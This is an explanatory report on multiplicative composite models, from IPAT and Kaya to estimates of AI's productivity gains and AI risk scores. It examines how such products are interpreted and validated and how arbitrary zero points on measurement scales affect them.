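# Multiplicative composite models of AI impact and how to validate them

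## What a multiplicative composite model claims

A multiplicative composite model is an equation that expresses one quantity as the product of several factors, each of which may have its own exponent. Environmental scientists have used such equations for half a century to break pollution down into population, consumption and technology. Analysts now use them to estimate what artificial intelligence (AI) will do for a country or an economy. The Effective Cognitive Population, for example, combines AI opportunity with governance for 144 countries.

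With two factors the equation is

Y = k × A^a × G^b

where Y is the result, A stands for technical capability and G for governance quality. The constant k sets the units, and a and b are the exponents. People who write equations of this shape can mean quite different things by them. An author may be stating a definition, or choosing a way to rank countries, or proposing a law of cause and effect, or working out the probability that a series of events will all happen. What counts as evidence against the equation depends on which of these the author means.

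### Exponents and logarithms

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log Y = log k + a × log A + b × log G

The exponents now act as ordinary weights. Economists call such an exponent an elasticity, which is approximately the percentage change in Y when that factor rises by 1 per cent and the other stays constant. If a is 0.5 and b is 1, a 10 per cent rise in governance quality raises Y by 10 per cent. A 10 per cent rise in capability multiplies Y by the square root of 1.1, raising it by 4.9 percent, close to the 5 per cent that the approximation gives. The approximation is less accurate for large changes. Doubling capability raises Y by 41 per cent, while the approximation gives 50 per cent.

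A multiplicative model implies that if governance is zero and has any positive exponent, Y is zero, however great the capability. Sometimes this is the intended result, as when a hospital has excellent diagnostic software but no electricity to run it. But zero on a governance index is usually the bottom of a constructed scale, and a country that scores zero still has some governance.

The gain from improving one factor also depends on the level of the other. If k and both exponents are 1, raising capability from 2 to 3 increases Y by 1 (from 2 to 3) when governance is 1, and by 5 (from 10 to 15) when governance is 5. Statisticians call this an interaction. It exists only on the original scale. Y rises by 50 per cent in both cases, so the interaction disappears when Y is measured in logarithms.

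Finally, a given percentage change in a factor has the same proportional effect on Y wherever it starts, so going from 10 to 11 does as much as going from 80 to 88. If a governance score runs from 0 to 1 and has an exponent of 1, raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles Y, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 12.5 per cent. A modeller who multiplies therefore assumes, perhaps without noticing, that small improvements among the worst performers matter a great deal.

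### Accounting identities: I = PAT and Kaya

The plainest products are accounting identities, which are true by the definition of their terms. The best known is I = P × A × T, or I = PAT, where I is a society's impact on the environment, P its population, A its economic output per person and T its environmental impact per unit of output. Written out in full, it is

impact = people × (output ÷ people) × (impact ÷ output)

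People and output cancel, and what remains is impact = impact. The Kaya identity, which carries the name of the Japanese energy economist Yoichi Kaya, does the same for carbon dioxide, with one more ratio:

emissions = population × (GDP ÷ population) × (energy ÷ GDP) × (emissions ÷ energy)

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change bases its emissions projections on this identity, according to a newsletter of the American Sociological Association (2004). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the factors' growth rates approximately add. If population grows by 1 per cent a year and output per person by 2, while energy per unit of output falls by 1.5 and emissions per unit of energy by 0.5, emissions grow by about 1 per cent a year. The identity doesn't show whether those four growth rates are plausible, or whether one of them can change without affecting the others.

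No data can refute an equation of this kind. I = PAT "must balance by definition", in the words of the same newsletter, so it is poorly suited to hypothesis tests. If the two sides differ, somebody has made a mistake. Calling an identity valid can therefore only mean that the figures cover the same years and territory, that the ratios cancel, and that the factors' names match what they measure.

The trouble usually lies in the factors' names. A National Academies publication describes output per person as "usually" a measure of affluence, but impact per unit of output as only "sometimes" a characteristic of technology. This caution is right, since *Socioeconomic driving forces behind air polluting emissions in Mexico*, which starts from the same identity, traces this ratio to the mix of industries in an economy as well as to its production technology. A country that replaces steelworks with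 banks lowers its T even if its technology stays the same.

### The dispute behind I = PAT

The equation came out of an argument in the early 1970s between the biologist Barry Commoner and two opponents, the biologist Paul Ehrlich and the physicist John Holdren. Legal Planet's *Barry Commoner's Instructive Errors* (2012) explains that they disagreed about which human driver did the most environmental harm, and therefore which remedy would help most.

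*A Brief History of "IPAT"* (Holdren, 2018), written in 1993, gives the fullest account of where I = PAT came from, though Holdren was a party to the dispute and his account is partisan. According to Holdren, Commoner began to argue in late 1969 that neither population growth nor affluence had much to do with the environmental crisis, and often attributed 95 per cent of it to faulty technology. In April 1971 Commoner and two coauthors published an equation in which pollution equals population, times production per person, times pollution per unit of production. Holdren likens this to discovering that gross national product equals population times gross national product per person. Yet in a critique of Commoner's book *The Closing Circle* that they circulated in late 1971 and published the next spring, he and Ehrlich used the same three terms with new labels, so I = PAT is more or less Commoner's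 identity with different letters.

Commoner set out his own numbers in an article of February 1972, which the U.S. Congress later reprinted in a hearing record. He worked through six pollutants in the United States. For nitrogen fertilizer the figures were these (the last column is a calculation from his ratios):

| | 1949 | 1968 | Ratio | Share of the rise, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 149.3 million | 199.8 million | 1.34 | about 15% |
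| Crop production per person (units per 10 million people) | 5.43 | 6.00 | 1.11 | about 5% |
| Fertilizer nitrogen per unit of crop production (tons) | 11,284 | 57,008 | 5.05 | about 80% |
| Total fertilizer nitrogen (tons) | 914,000 | 6,841,000 | 7.48 | 100% |

The three ratios multiply to the total, apart from rounding, but their percentage increases of 34, 11 and 405 add up to only 450, while fertilizer use rose by 648 per cent. The remaining 200 or so percentage points come from the factors growing together, and the identity does not determine how to divide them among the factors.

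People who accept the same data can therefore still disagree about how much each factor contributed. If only population had grown after 1949, fertilizer use would have risen by about 5 per cent as much as it did. If everything except population had grown, the rise would have been about 29 per cent smaller. Calculated with logarithms, population's share is 15 per cent. All three figures are arithmetically correct. Across his six cases, Commoner attributed 12 to 20 per cent of the change to population and 40 to 90 per cent to technology, and logarithms of his ratios roughly reproduce these ranges. For fertilizer, technology comes out well ahead by all three methods, which supports his emphasis on it. For lead from petrol, however, miles driven per person grew more than lead per mile in his own table, and he doubted whether "affluence" was the right word for people driving further because they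 had moved to the suburbs.

The choice of what to measure matters as much as the method of dividing its growth among factors. Ehrlich and Holdren (1971) made this point in *Impact of Population Growth* against the demographer Ansley Coale, who had played down population's role by noting how fast electricity use had grown. Electricity use rose by 760 per cent between 1940 and 1969, but partly because electricity was replacing other forms of energy. Total energy use rose by 140 per cent. Population grew by 53 per cent, so the simplest assumption attributes 38 per cent of the rise in total energy use to population, but a far smaller share of the rise in electricity use.

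The impact term may not measure impact itself. Commoner measured emissions, and conceded that these need not match concentrations in the environment or the harm done there. He looked for outside checks and found one for lead. His computed emissions had risen by about 400 per cent, and layers of glacier ice showed a similar increase. Such evidence is relevant to an identity because it supports the interpretation of a term, but it doesn't explain why the term changed.

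### The objection that the factors influence one another

When Ehrlich and Holdren introduced I = PAT, they asked readers to assume "for a moment" that a change in population causes no change in affluence or technology, or vice versa, but immediately added that this was untrue. Holdren points out that even under this assumption, a worse technology does more damage in a populous, affluent society than in a small, poor one, which is the interaction described above. Without the assumption, we can no longer calculate the damage from a change in one factor using the equation alone.

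Ehrlich and Holdren's *Science* article of March 1971 has the clearest version of the problem. It begins with I = P × F, where F is the impact per person, and then corrects this to I = P × F(P), because the impact per person depends on the size of the population. A larger population has to mine poorer ores and farm poorer land, which takes more energy per person. If every person has a road or telephone link to every other, the number of links grows much faster than the number of people. There are also thresholds. For example, a lake may break down the sewage of 500 people but turn foul with 505. They concluded that there was little ground for assuming, as they said Commoner and others did, that population growth of 1 per cent increases impact by only 1 per cent.

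In this report's terms, that is a claim about an elasticity. Suppose impact per person rises with population to the power 0.2. A 10 per cent larger population then raises impact by about 12 per cent, because the exponent for population's full effect is 1 + 0.2 = 1.2. The identity still holds with an exponent of 1 on population, because measured impact per person rises by about 2 per cent. So the exponents in an identity do not measure the effects of changing its factors. *The POETICs of industrial carbon dioxide emissions in Japan* describes I = PAT as making impact "due equal parts" to population, affluence and technology, which is true only in the sense that each has an exponent of 1.

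Accounts still differ on how much the two sides disagreed. Legal Planet describes Ehrlich as treating population as the fundamental driver. Kates (2000), who was not part of the dispute, calls it a common mistake to describe it as population against technology. The 1971 article gives some support to each account. Its opening proposition is that population growth does disproportionate harm, and it also calls population control necessary but insufficient. *The IPAT Equation and Its Variants* (Chertow, 2000) recounts that people first used the equation to identify the most damaging factor, and that industrial ecologists later used it to show how far better technology could offset growth. Sociologists had to write a regression version to test the exponents.

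### Scoring rules, causal models and probability chains

A scoring rule is a formula that someone chooses to rank or rate cases. A foundation might multiply capability by governance to decide which countries to fund, because it does not want to reward capability where governance is very poor. It need not believe that the two factors multiply in reality. The exponents express how much of one factor the foundation will accept in place of the other. For example, with exponents of 0.5 on capability and 1 on governance, a country with half the governance quality needs four times the capability to get the same score. Such a rule is valid if it serves its stated purpose, its ingredients measure what they should, and the ranking does not depend on arbitrary details. Evidence for its validity comes from the judgement of people who know the cases and from recalculating the ranking with other reasonable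 weights and formulas. A finding that the effects of capability and governance on real benefits add instead of multiplying would matter only if the foundation also used the score to predict benefits.

A causal product model predicts that raising capability by 10 per cent while leaving governance alone will raise the outcome by a certain percentage, which is the same in well and badly governed countries. The model is valid if interventions have the effects it predicts. The best evidence comes from cases in which one factor changes while the other stays fixed. For example, irrigation alone might double a farm's yield and fertilizer alone might triple it. Farms with both should then get six times the original yield if the effects multiply, but only four times if the gains add. Data from farms with only one of the two can't distinguish these possibilities, and neither can a correlation between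 yield and either input alone.

Whether an equation is an identity or a causal claim often depends on how its author measured the last factor. Suppose Y is the economic benefit a country gets from AI, A is capability, and G is governance quality. If an analyst defines G as benefit per unit of capability, then Y = A × G is true by definition for every country, and we learn nothing about governance from it. If G instead comes from a survey of courts and regulators, made without reference to the benefit, the equation can fail.

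Probability chains look similar, but probability theory fixes their form. The probability that several steps all occur equals the probability of the first, times that of the second given the first, and so on, with every exponent equal to 1. If a company has a 50 per cent chance of building a system, a 40 per cent chance of releasing it once built, and a 20 per cent chance of causing an accident once it has released it, the chance of the whole sequence is 4 per cent. Multiplying these conditional probabilities is always valid, but the list of steps or the numbers can be wrong. Forecasters may use a step's overall probability instead of its probability given the earlier steps. For example, two events that each have a 50 per cent chance and always occur together have a joint chance of 50 per cent, not 25. Forecasters may also leave out other routes to the same accident, in which case 4 per cent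 is the probability of one route and too low for the accident overall.

A chain is valid if its steps together make up the event in question and their conditional probabilities are right. Evidence for its validity comes from how often comparable steps have followed one another in the past, and from a forecaster's record over many predictions. A single accident does not show that an estimate of 4 per cent was wrong, since events with a 4 per cent chance happen about one time in twenty-five.

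## Estimates of AI's effects that are built by multiplying

Economists often estimate how much AI will raise productivity by multiplying a few percentages. Their estimates of extra annual growth range from less than a tenth of a percentage point to more than one, although the formula changes little from paper to paper. People who assess the dangers of AI systems also multiply, usually likelihood by severity. The economic estimates are causal claims, whereas most of the risk calculations are rules for assigning scores.

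### The task-based productivity product

Most of the economic estimates start from a calculation by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, treats the economy as a collection of tasks. The total gain then depends on the fraction of tasks that AI affects and the average cost saving on them. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, split these two quantities into four terms:

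TFP gain over ten years = E × P × C × L

TFP, or total factor productivity, is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. E is the share of GDP that comes from tasks exposed to AI, meaning tasks that AI could speed up substantially. P is the share of those tasks for which using AI will be profitable. C is the average saving in labour costs, and L is labour's share of value added in exposed work.

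According to Aghion and Bunel, Acemoglu's inputs are 19.9 per cent, 23 per cent, 27 per cent and 0.57. The first two multiply to 4.6 per cent of GDP. Saving 27 per cent on labour that makes up 57 per cent of costs lowers total costs by 15.4 per cent. Multiplying 4.6 per cent by 15.4 per cent gives 0.7 per cent over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. (Acemoglu's working paper of May 2024 has a labour share of 0.535, which gives 0.66 per cent.)

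These inputs come from studies of different technologies. The exposure figure relies on ratings by Eloundou and colleagues of what language models could do in 2023. The profitability figure of 23 per cent comes from Svanberg and colleagues, who studied which tasks US firms would find worth the cost of using computer vision. The saving of 27 per cent averages results from an experiment on analysts and a study of customer service staff, both of which involved chatbots.

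Much of the formula is true by definition. If 20 per cent of GDP comes from exposed tasks and AI is profitable to use in 23 per cent of those, then it is profitable in tasks that produce 4.6 per cent of GDP, as long as both shares use the same weights. Multiplying the labour saving by labour's share of costs is also true by definition. The causal claim is in the remaining multiplication, which turns a cost saving on 4.6 per cent of GDP into a gain for the whole economy. Acemoglu relies on a theorem for that step.

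### Hulten's theorem

The theorem carries the name of the economist Charles Hulten. In logarithms, for small changes, it is

change in log TFP ≈ sum over tasks of (weight of the task × change in the log productivity of the task)

The weight, known as a Domar weight, is the value of what the task produces divided by GDP. If a task accounts for 5 per cent of GDP and becomes 10 per cent cheaper, the economy gains about 0.5 per cent. Firms will also reorganise to make more use of the cheaper task, but this adds very little at first, because they had already chosen the best mix at the old prices.

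The sum over thousands of tasks equals s × π, where s is the combined weight of the affected tasks and π is their average gain, weighted by the size of each task. An average of two experiments is a good substitute for this weighted average only if the work of analysts and customer service staff is typical of the work that AI will affect.

Tamkin and McCrory (2025), in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, explain that the theorem holds in a competitive economy without distortions, and only as a first-order approximation. Aghion and Bunel use the formula but doubt the competition condition, warning that a few large firms dominate the data and computing power that AI needs. They also point out that the formula leaves out AI's help in producing new ideas, which could raise growth permanently.

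The restriction to small changes matters most when AI saves a lot of time. Tamkin and McCrory mention home inspectors, who might write reports faster with AI but still have to travel to each property. Suppose an inspector spends half the working day on reports and half on visits, and AI makes the reports five times as fast. The logarithmic formula multiplies output by the square root of 5, a 124 per cent increase. But if every inspection needs one report and one visit, the time per inspection falls from 1 to 0.6, and output rises by only 67 per cent. If AI makes the reports only 10 per cent faster, the two methods give similar increases of 4.9 and 4.8 per cent.

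### The same product with other inputs

Aghion and Bunel keep Acemoglu's formula and labour share but replace the other three inputs. For exposure they take 60 per cent, from Pizzinelli and colleagues, who looked at the abilities that jobs require instead of their tasks. They raise the profitable share to 50 per cent because computing costs have been falling by about 22 per cent a year, whereas the figure of 23 per cent assumes that costs stay where they are. They raise the saving to 40 per cent by adding a study of programmers and using a later, higher figure for customer service. The result is

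0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068

or 6.8 per cent over ten years, which is 0.68 percentage points a year and nearly ten times Acemoglu's figure. In logarithms, about half of the difference comes from exposure, a third from profitability and the rest from the saving.

They also give an interval for each input. Multiplying the lowest values together gives 0.07 points, and multiplying the highest gives 1.24 points. They call 0.68 their median estimate, but it is the product of their preferred inputs, not the median of a probability distribution. Their preferred saving of 40 per cent is the top of its interval (27 to 40 per cent), and their preferred exposure of 60 per cent is close to the top of its interval (18.5 to 68 per cent).

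Another problem with swapping inputs one at a time is that P depends on which tasks count as exposed, because it is the share of *exposed* tasks in which using AI is profitable. A definition that covers 60 per cent of the economy instead of 20 probably includes many tasks where AI is less useful. The profitable share and the average saving should then fall, but Aghion and Bunel raise both along with the exposed share.

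Even the units of the saving are uncertain. Aghion and Bunel describe a result of 40 per cent for analysts as a gain in productivity, while Tamkin and McCrory list what appears to be the same result as a saving of time. Producing 40 per cent more per hour reduces the time needed for each piece of work by 29 per cent, while a 40 per cent reduction in time raises output per hour by 67 per cent.

Economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, apply the method to the G7. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, multiply three terms:

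gain = gain per task × exposure × adoption

They set the gain per task at 30 per cent. Exposure is 50 to 80 per cent of tasks in sectors such as finance and software, and about 10 to 30 per cent in farming, mining and construction. Adoption is the share of firms that will use AI in their core business by 2034. They project it from the spread of electricity (slow), computers and the internet (medium) and mobile phones (fast). If adoption is 30 per cent, a sector with half its tasks exposed would gain 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 4.5 per cent over the decade, and one with a tenth exposed would gain 0.9 per cent.

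Filippucci and colleagues replace Acemoglu's profitable share with adoption and leave out the labour share. They argue that people in the experiments worked with computers and office space as well as their own labour, so the time saved counts as a gain in TFP without further adjustment. Acemoglu's version would multiply the same gain by a labour share of 0.57, making it 43 per cent smaller. Part of the disagreement is therefore about the formula, and better measurements of exposure or adoption would not settle that part.

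The estimated gain is 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year for the United States and the United Kingdom, and 0.2 to 0.8 for Italy and Japan. Differences in adoption explain much of this gap. The lowest projected adoption rate is 30 per cent for the group that includes the US and the UK, and 15 per cent for the group that includes Italy and Japan. That difference alone would halve the gain. The UK and Japan also lack comparable surveys, so the researchers inferred adoption there from digital infrastructure, skills and the mix of industries. The mix of industries therefore affects the estimate twice, through exposure and through inferred adoption. This may be realistic, but it means the two factors are not independent evidence.

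These figures are for labour productivity, or output per unit of labour, which also rises when firms invest in more equipment. They are larger than the corresponding TFP figures. A review by the same group, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity*, puts the TFP gain for the United States at around 0.3 to 0.7 points a year. The group's earlier model, which also traced how industries supply one another, gave 0.25 to 0.6, according to Filippucci, Gal and Schief, in *Miracle or Myth?*

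Tamkin and McCrory, who work at the AI developer Anthropic, take their savings from use instead of experiments. They had Anthropic's model Claude read 100,000 conversations that people had held with it and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI and how long it took with it. The typical saving was about 80 per cent. They then applied Hulten's theorem:

gain in log labour productivity = sum over tasks of (wage share × log of (time without AI ÷ time with AI))

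A task's wage share is its occupation's share of all US wages multiplied by the fraction of working time spent on the task. The estimate assigns no gain to tasks that did not appear in the conversations. Assuming that the whole economy adopts current models within ten years, the estimate is 1.8 percentage points a year, or about 1.1 points of TFP after multiplying by a labour share of 0.6.

Tamkin and McCrory's total of 18 log points over the decade is about 15 times Acemoglu's figure. An 80 per cent time saving is a fivefold speed-up, with a logarithm of 1.61, about six times the 0.27 in Acemoglu's product. If every affected task had this saving, those tasks would account for about 11 per cent of wages, compared with the 4.6 per cent of GDP in Acemoglu's calculation. Most of the difference therefore comes from the time saved per task, where Tamkin and McCrory's evidence is weakest.

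| Estimate | Inputs | Extra growth a year, in percentage points | Growth of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, as Aghion and Bunel report it | 19.9% exposed × 23% profitable × 27% saving × 0.57 labour share | 0.07 | TFP |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% exposed × 50% profitable × 40% saving × 0.57 labour share | 0.68 (range 0.07–1.24) | TFP |
| Filippucci and colleagues, US and UK | 30% gain × exposure by sector × 30% to about 60% adoption | 0.4–1.3 | Labour productivity |
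| Filippucci and colleagues, Italy and Japan | 30% gain × exposure by sector × 15–50% adoption | 0.2–0.8 | Labour productivity |
| Tamkin and McCrory, US | About 80% time saving, weighted by wages, with universal adoption | 1.8 (about 1.1 for TFP) | Labour productivity |

Tamkin and McCrory checked some of their inputs. Claude's estimates changed little when they reworded the question, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 between versions. They also compared its estimates with recorded times for 1,000 software tasks. The rank correlation was 0.44, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates, although Claude overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones. This is fair evidence that Claude can tell longer programming jobs from shorter ones, but little evidence that it can do the same in law or teaching. It also does not test the other half of the ratio, the time people spend when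 they use AI.

That second estimate is probably too low, because a transcript doesn't show how long people spend checking and correcting the answer. Tamkin and McCrory acknowledge this, and note that randomised trials have mostly found smaller savings (56, 40, 26 and 14 per cent) and that some found AI slowed people down. People also tend to bring Claude tasks they expect it to help with.

Anthropic later added what amounts to another factor, the rate at which Claude completes tasks successfully. The Decoder reports that this cut the estimate roughly in half. It also reports that complex tasks offer larger time savings but fail more often, so multiplying an average saving by an average success rate would give too high a figure. Suppose half of all tasks take 90 per cent less time when Claude succeeds, which it does in 40 per cent of cases, while the other half take 50 per cent less time and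 Claude succeeds in 80 per cent of cases. If failures save nothing, the true average saving is 38 per cent, but the product of the two averages is 42 per cent.

### Products that compare countries

*The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), applies a similar idea to the whole world. It starts with a boost to TFP and scales it by the interaction of each sector's exposure to AI, the country's preparedness (its institutions, digital infrastructure and skills) and the country's access to the necessary chips and data. The Effective Cognitive Population similarly pairs opportunity with governance. But the IMF paper then feeds the result into a model of the world economy with trade, investment and prices, so its final GDP figures are no longer a simple product.

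In their scenarios, AI raises global TFP by 0.8 to 2.4 per cent over a decade and global GDP by 1.3 to nearly 4 per cent. The United States gains the most, 1.9 to 5.6 per cent of GDP. China is near the middle because it is well prepared but has a larger manufacturing sector, which is less exposed to AI. Advanced economies could gain more than twice as much as low-income countries, and better preparation in poorer countries would narrow this gap but not close it.

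Multiplication builds part of that last result into the model. Cerutti and colleagues cite estimates that up to 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies are highly exposed to AI, compared with 26 per cent in low-income countries. Even if preparedness and access were equal everywhere, gains proportional to these shares would give low-income countries only 43 per cent of the boost that advanced economies get. Such a calculation leaves out whether a clinic or farm advice service with AI does more good where there are few doctors or agronomists.

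*Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, a 2025 working paper of the Bank for International Settlements, also combines exposure and readiness, covering 56 economies and 16 industries. It measures exposure with US data and readiness with the IMF's preparedness index. With data on this many industries and countries, researchers can at least check whether exposed industries grow faster in well-prepared countries than in others, as an interaction implies.

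### Expected harm and risk scores

Among the products used to estimate risk, expected harm has the firmest basis. It is the probability of an event multiplied by the loss the event would cause. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) give an equation in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* for the expected harm of an action that an AI agent takes by itself. They use it to estimate the expected harm from the cycle in which data feed a model, the model guides an agent, and the agent's actions produce new data.

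Suppose an agent pays 10,000 refunds a day, gets one in 1,000 wrong and loses £50 on each mistake. The expected loss is £500 a day. If staff catch a fifth of the mistakes before any money leaves, it falls to £400. This is a short probability chain with a loss at the end. (Forecasters of AI catastrophe use longer chains of the same kind.)

Expected harm doesn't show how the mistakes are distributed. Darapaneni and colleagues use the term "cross-layer cascade" for a failure that spreads through the system, such as when a poisoned document leads to a harmful action. If one bad document makes every refund wrong on one day in 1,000, and no refunds are wrong on other days, the expected loss is still £500 a day. But the company loses £500,000 on the bad day, which might bankrupt it.

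Risk scores replace probabilities and losses with ratings. A developer might rate a danger from 1 to 5 on likelihood, severity and observability, then multiply the three ratings. Engineers have long used products of this kind to decide which faults to fix first. The observability scale has to be reversed, with 5 for a failure that is hard to notice, or the score will rise as failures become easier to catch. Even then, a rare disaster (1 × 5 × 4) gets the same score as a common nuisance (5 × 1 × 4). Treating the two alike may be acceptable, but someone should make that choice deliberately.

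A score also needs a limit above which the developer will act. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company should state the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on this, and the companies' thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". Without a limit, a company can use a risk score of 40 out of 125 to help rank its problems, but not to decide whether to release a model.

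In *CORTEX*, Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025) propose a score that is multiplicative only in its first step. They sorted more than 1,200 recorded AI incidents into 29 groups of vulnerabilities. For each vulnerability, they multiply likelihood by impact and apply an exponential function intended to reflect risk aversion. They then combine the result with ratings for context, governance tier, technical exposure, deployment conditions and the risk that remains after safeguards, using a weighted aggregation whose weights the user can adjust.

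To illustrate how this differs from a pure product, suppose the core and the average of the other ratings each have a weight of 0.5, and all are on a scale from 0 to 1. A system with a core of 0.1 and other ratings of 0.8 scores 0.45, and so does a system with a core of 0.7 and other ratings of 0.2. Multiplying instead would give 0.08 and 0.14. With the weighted sum, poor conditions can therefore produce a substantial score even when the likelihood of failure is close to zero. That might suit an auditor who distrusts the likelihood estimates, but it would mislead someone who reads the score as expected harm.

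CORTEX also includes a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws the uncertain inputs many times and recalculates the score each time. If the formula is right, the spread of results shows how much the uncertainty in the inputs affects the score. The simulation can't test the formula itself, because every draw uses it.

### Decisions and tests

The economists use their multiplied estimates to advise governments. Filippucci and colleagues recommend digital infrastructure, training and competition to raise adoption, and Aghion and Bunel argue for stronger competition policy. Cerutti and colleagues use theirs to compare better preparation with restricted access. For such purposes the ranking of the factors may matter more than the total, but in a pure product the best target is whichever factor costs least to raise by a given percentage, and none of these formulas includes that cost.

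None of the estimates comes with a growth figure that would count as evidence against it. Tamkin and McCrory say theirs is not a prediction, because it assumes universal adoption and no further progress in AI. Cerutti and colleagues call their results scenarios. Aghion and Bunel compare the estimate they get by multiplying with the productivity gains from electricity and digital technology, which suggest 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year. This comparison assumes that AI will resemble those technologies.

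National statistics would be a poor way to test these estimates anyway. US TFP growth averaged 0.7 per cent a year from 2015 to 2024 and 1.6 per cent from 1995 to 2004, according to Tamkin and McCrory, so an extra 0.07 points would be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. An extra 1.1 points would be visible, but its absence could be due to slow adoption. A more useful test would be to record savings, exposure and adoption in many industries first, and then check whether their product predicts which industries' productivity rises most.

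Muhammad and colleagues offer CORTEX for risk registers, audits and regulatory compliance checks. They built its categories from incidents, so those same incidents can't validate its scores. To test the scores independently, auditors would have to score systems before any incident occurs, then check whether higher-scoring systems cause more harm and whether likelihood × impact alone predicts that harm just as well.

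## Measurement scales and zero points

Most factors in the economic estimates are shares of GDP or percentage savings, for which zero has an obvious meaning. If AI affects no tasks, the exposed share is zero and so is the gain. Governance indices, benchmark scores and risk ratings rarely have such a zero. An arbitrary zero point does not affect the ranking when an analyst adds the scores, but it can when the analyst multiplies them.

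### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The usual vocabulary comes from an American psychologist who studied loudness. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales by how far we can change the numbers without losing the information in them. (His simplest type, the nominal scale, uses numbers only as labels, like those on football shirts.)

- An ordinal scale gives only an order, as with the hardness of minerals. We can replace 1, 2 and 3 with 1, 10 and 11 and lose nothing.
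- On an interval scale, equal differences mean the same thing everywhere, but the zero is a convention. A rise from 10°C to 20°C equals a rise from 20°C to 30°C. But 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, since the same two temperatures are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit.
- A ratio scale also has a true zero, as length and weight do. We can change the unit, from inches to feet for example, but nothing else.

Stevens also gives a test for a scale's type. If a scale still serves its purpose after we add a constant to every value, it isn't a ratio scale. If it still does after we square every value, it isn't even an interval scale.

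Suppose experts rate each country's courts and regulators, and an institute turns the ratings into a governance index from 0 to 100. If the institute shifted the index to run from 100 to 200, people who use it to compare countries would lose no information, so it isn't a ratio scale. It is an interval scale only if the institute can show that going from 30 to 40 is as large an improvement as going from 70 to 80. Otherwise it is ordinal. Some indices put the average country at zero, which gives about half of all countries a negative score. Multiplying such an index by capability would lower the result for a country with a negative score each time its capability rose.

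A benchmark score is harder to classify because the answer depends on what the score is used to measure. As a count of solved problems it has a true zero, and a system that solves 80 per cent has solved twice as many as one that solves 40 per cent. As a measure of capability it has no true zero, because a system that solves nothing on a hard test may do well on an easier one. Guessing also shifts the zero point, since a system that guesses at random on a test with four options per question scores about 25 per cent. Scores of 50 and 75 per cent have a ratio of 1.5, but they are 25 and 50 points above the guessing level, which is a ratio of 2.

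Changing the kind of measurement doesn't remove the problem. Busemeyer and Jones point out in *Analysis of Multiplicative Combination Rules* that speed and accuracy both measure task performance but usually don't rise in proportion to each other, so at most one of them can be a linear measure of performance. The same goes for an AI system's benchmark percentage and the length of the tasks it can finish. Task length in minutes has a true zero, but doubling it need not double the capability.

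Stevens also argued that a scale's type determines which statistics are appropriate, and statisticians have disputed this ever since. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that people who use his categories ignore both the early criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis. Stevens allowed that averaging ordinal scores often gives useful results. However, this dispute doesn't change how a shifted zero affects a product, because that effect follows from arithmetic.

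### Moving the zero

Suppose country X scores 8 on capability and 2 on governance, while country Y scores 5 and 4. The institute that publishes the governance scores then adds 5 to each of them.

| | Capability | Governance | Sum | Product | Governance after adding 5 | New sum | New product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 2 | 10 | 16 | 7 | 15 | 56 |
| Y | 5 | 4 | 9 | 20 | 9 | 14 | 45 |

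Y has the higher product before the change and X has it afterwards, though nothing in either country has changed. The sums both rise by 5, so X stays one point ahead. The reason is visible when we write out the new product, with c for the constant:

A × (G + c) = A × G + c × A

Moving the zero adds an amount proportional to capability to each score. In this example, any c above 1.33 puts X ahead, and as c grows the ranking approaches a ranking by capability alone.

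Addition requires comparable units. If the institute multiplied governance by 10 instead, the sums would become 28 and 45, and Y would overtake X unless the analyst also cut the weight on governance. The products would become 160 and 200, so their ranking would not change. Analysts must therefore justify the units or weights when they add scores, and the zeros when they multiply them. The zeros are usually harder to justify, because an analyst can change a weight openly while the zero comes with the index.

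The justification for a zero depends on the kind of model. In a scoring rule, zero is the level of governance at which a country gets no credit for its capability, and whoever designs the rule can choose and state that level. In a causal model, zero is a claim that benefits vanish at that level of governance, which data could contradict. In a probability chain, zero has a fixed meaning, which is that a step cannot happen. A governance score of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 can't be used in a chain because it isn't a probability.

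### What psychologists found when they multiplied questionnaire answers

Psychologists ran into this problem when testing expectancy theories of motivation, which hold that people's effort depends on how likely they think it is to produce a result, multiplied by how much they value that result. Researchers measured both factors with questionnaires. *Implications of a Measurement Problem for Expectancy Theory Research* (1973) showed that moving only the arbitrary zero points of the two scales could greatly change the correlation between the product of the scores and measures of effort. Whether a researcher found support for the theory could therefore depend on how the questionnaire numbered its answers.

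*The Problem of Analyzing Multiplicative Composites* (Evans, 1991) explains that the simple correlation between a product and another variable has no clear interpretation unless both components have ratio scales, because adding a constant to either component can change the correlation. Evans recommended testing whether the product adds anything to a regression that already includes both components, because shifting their zero points does not change the result of that test.

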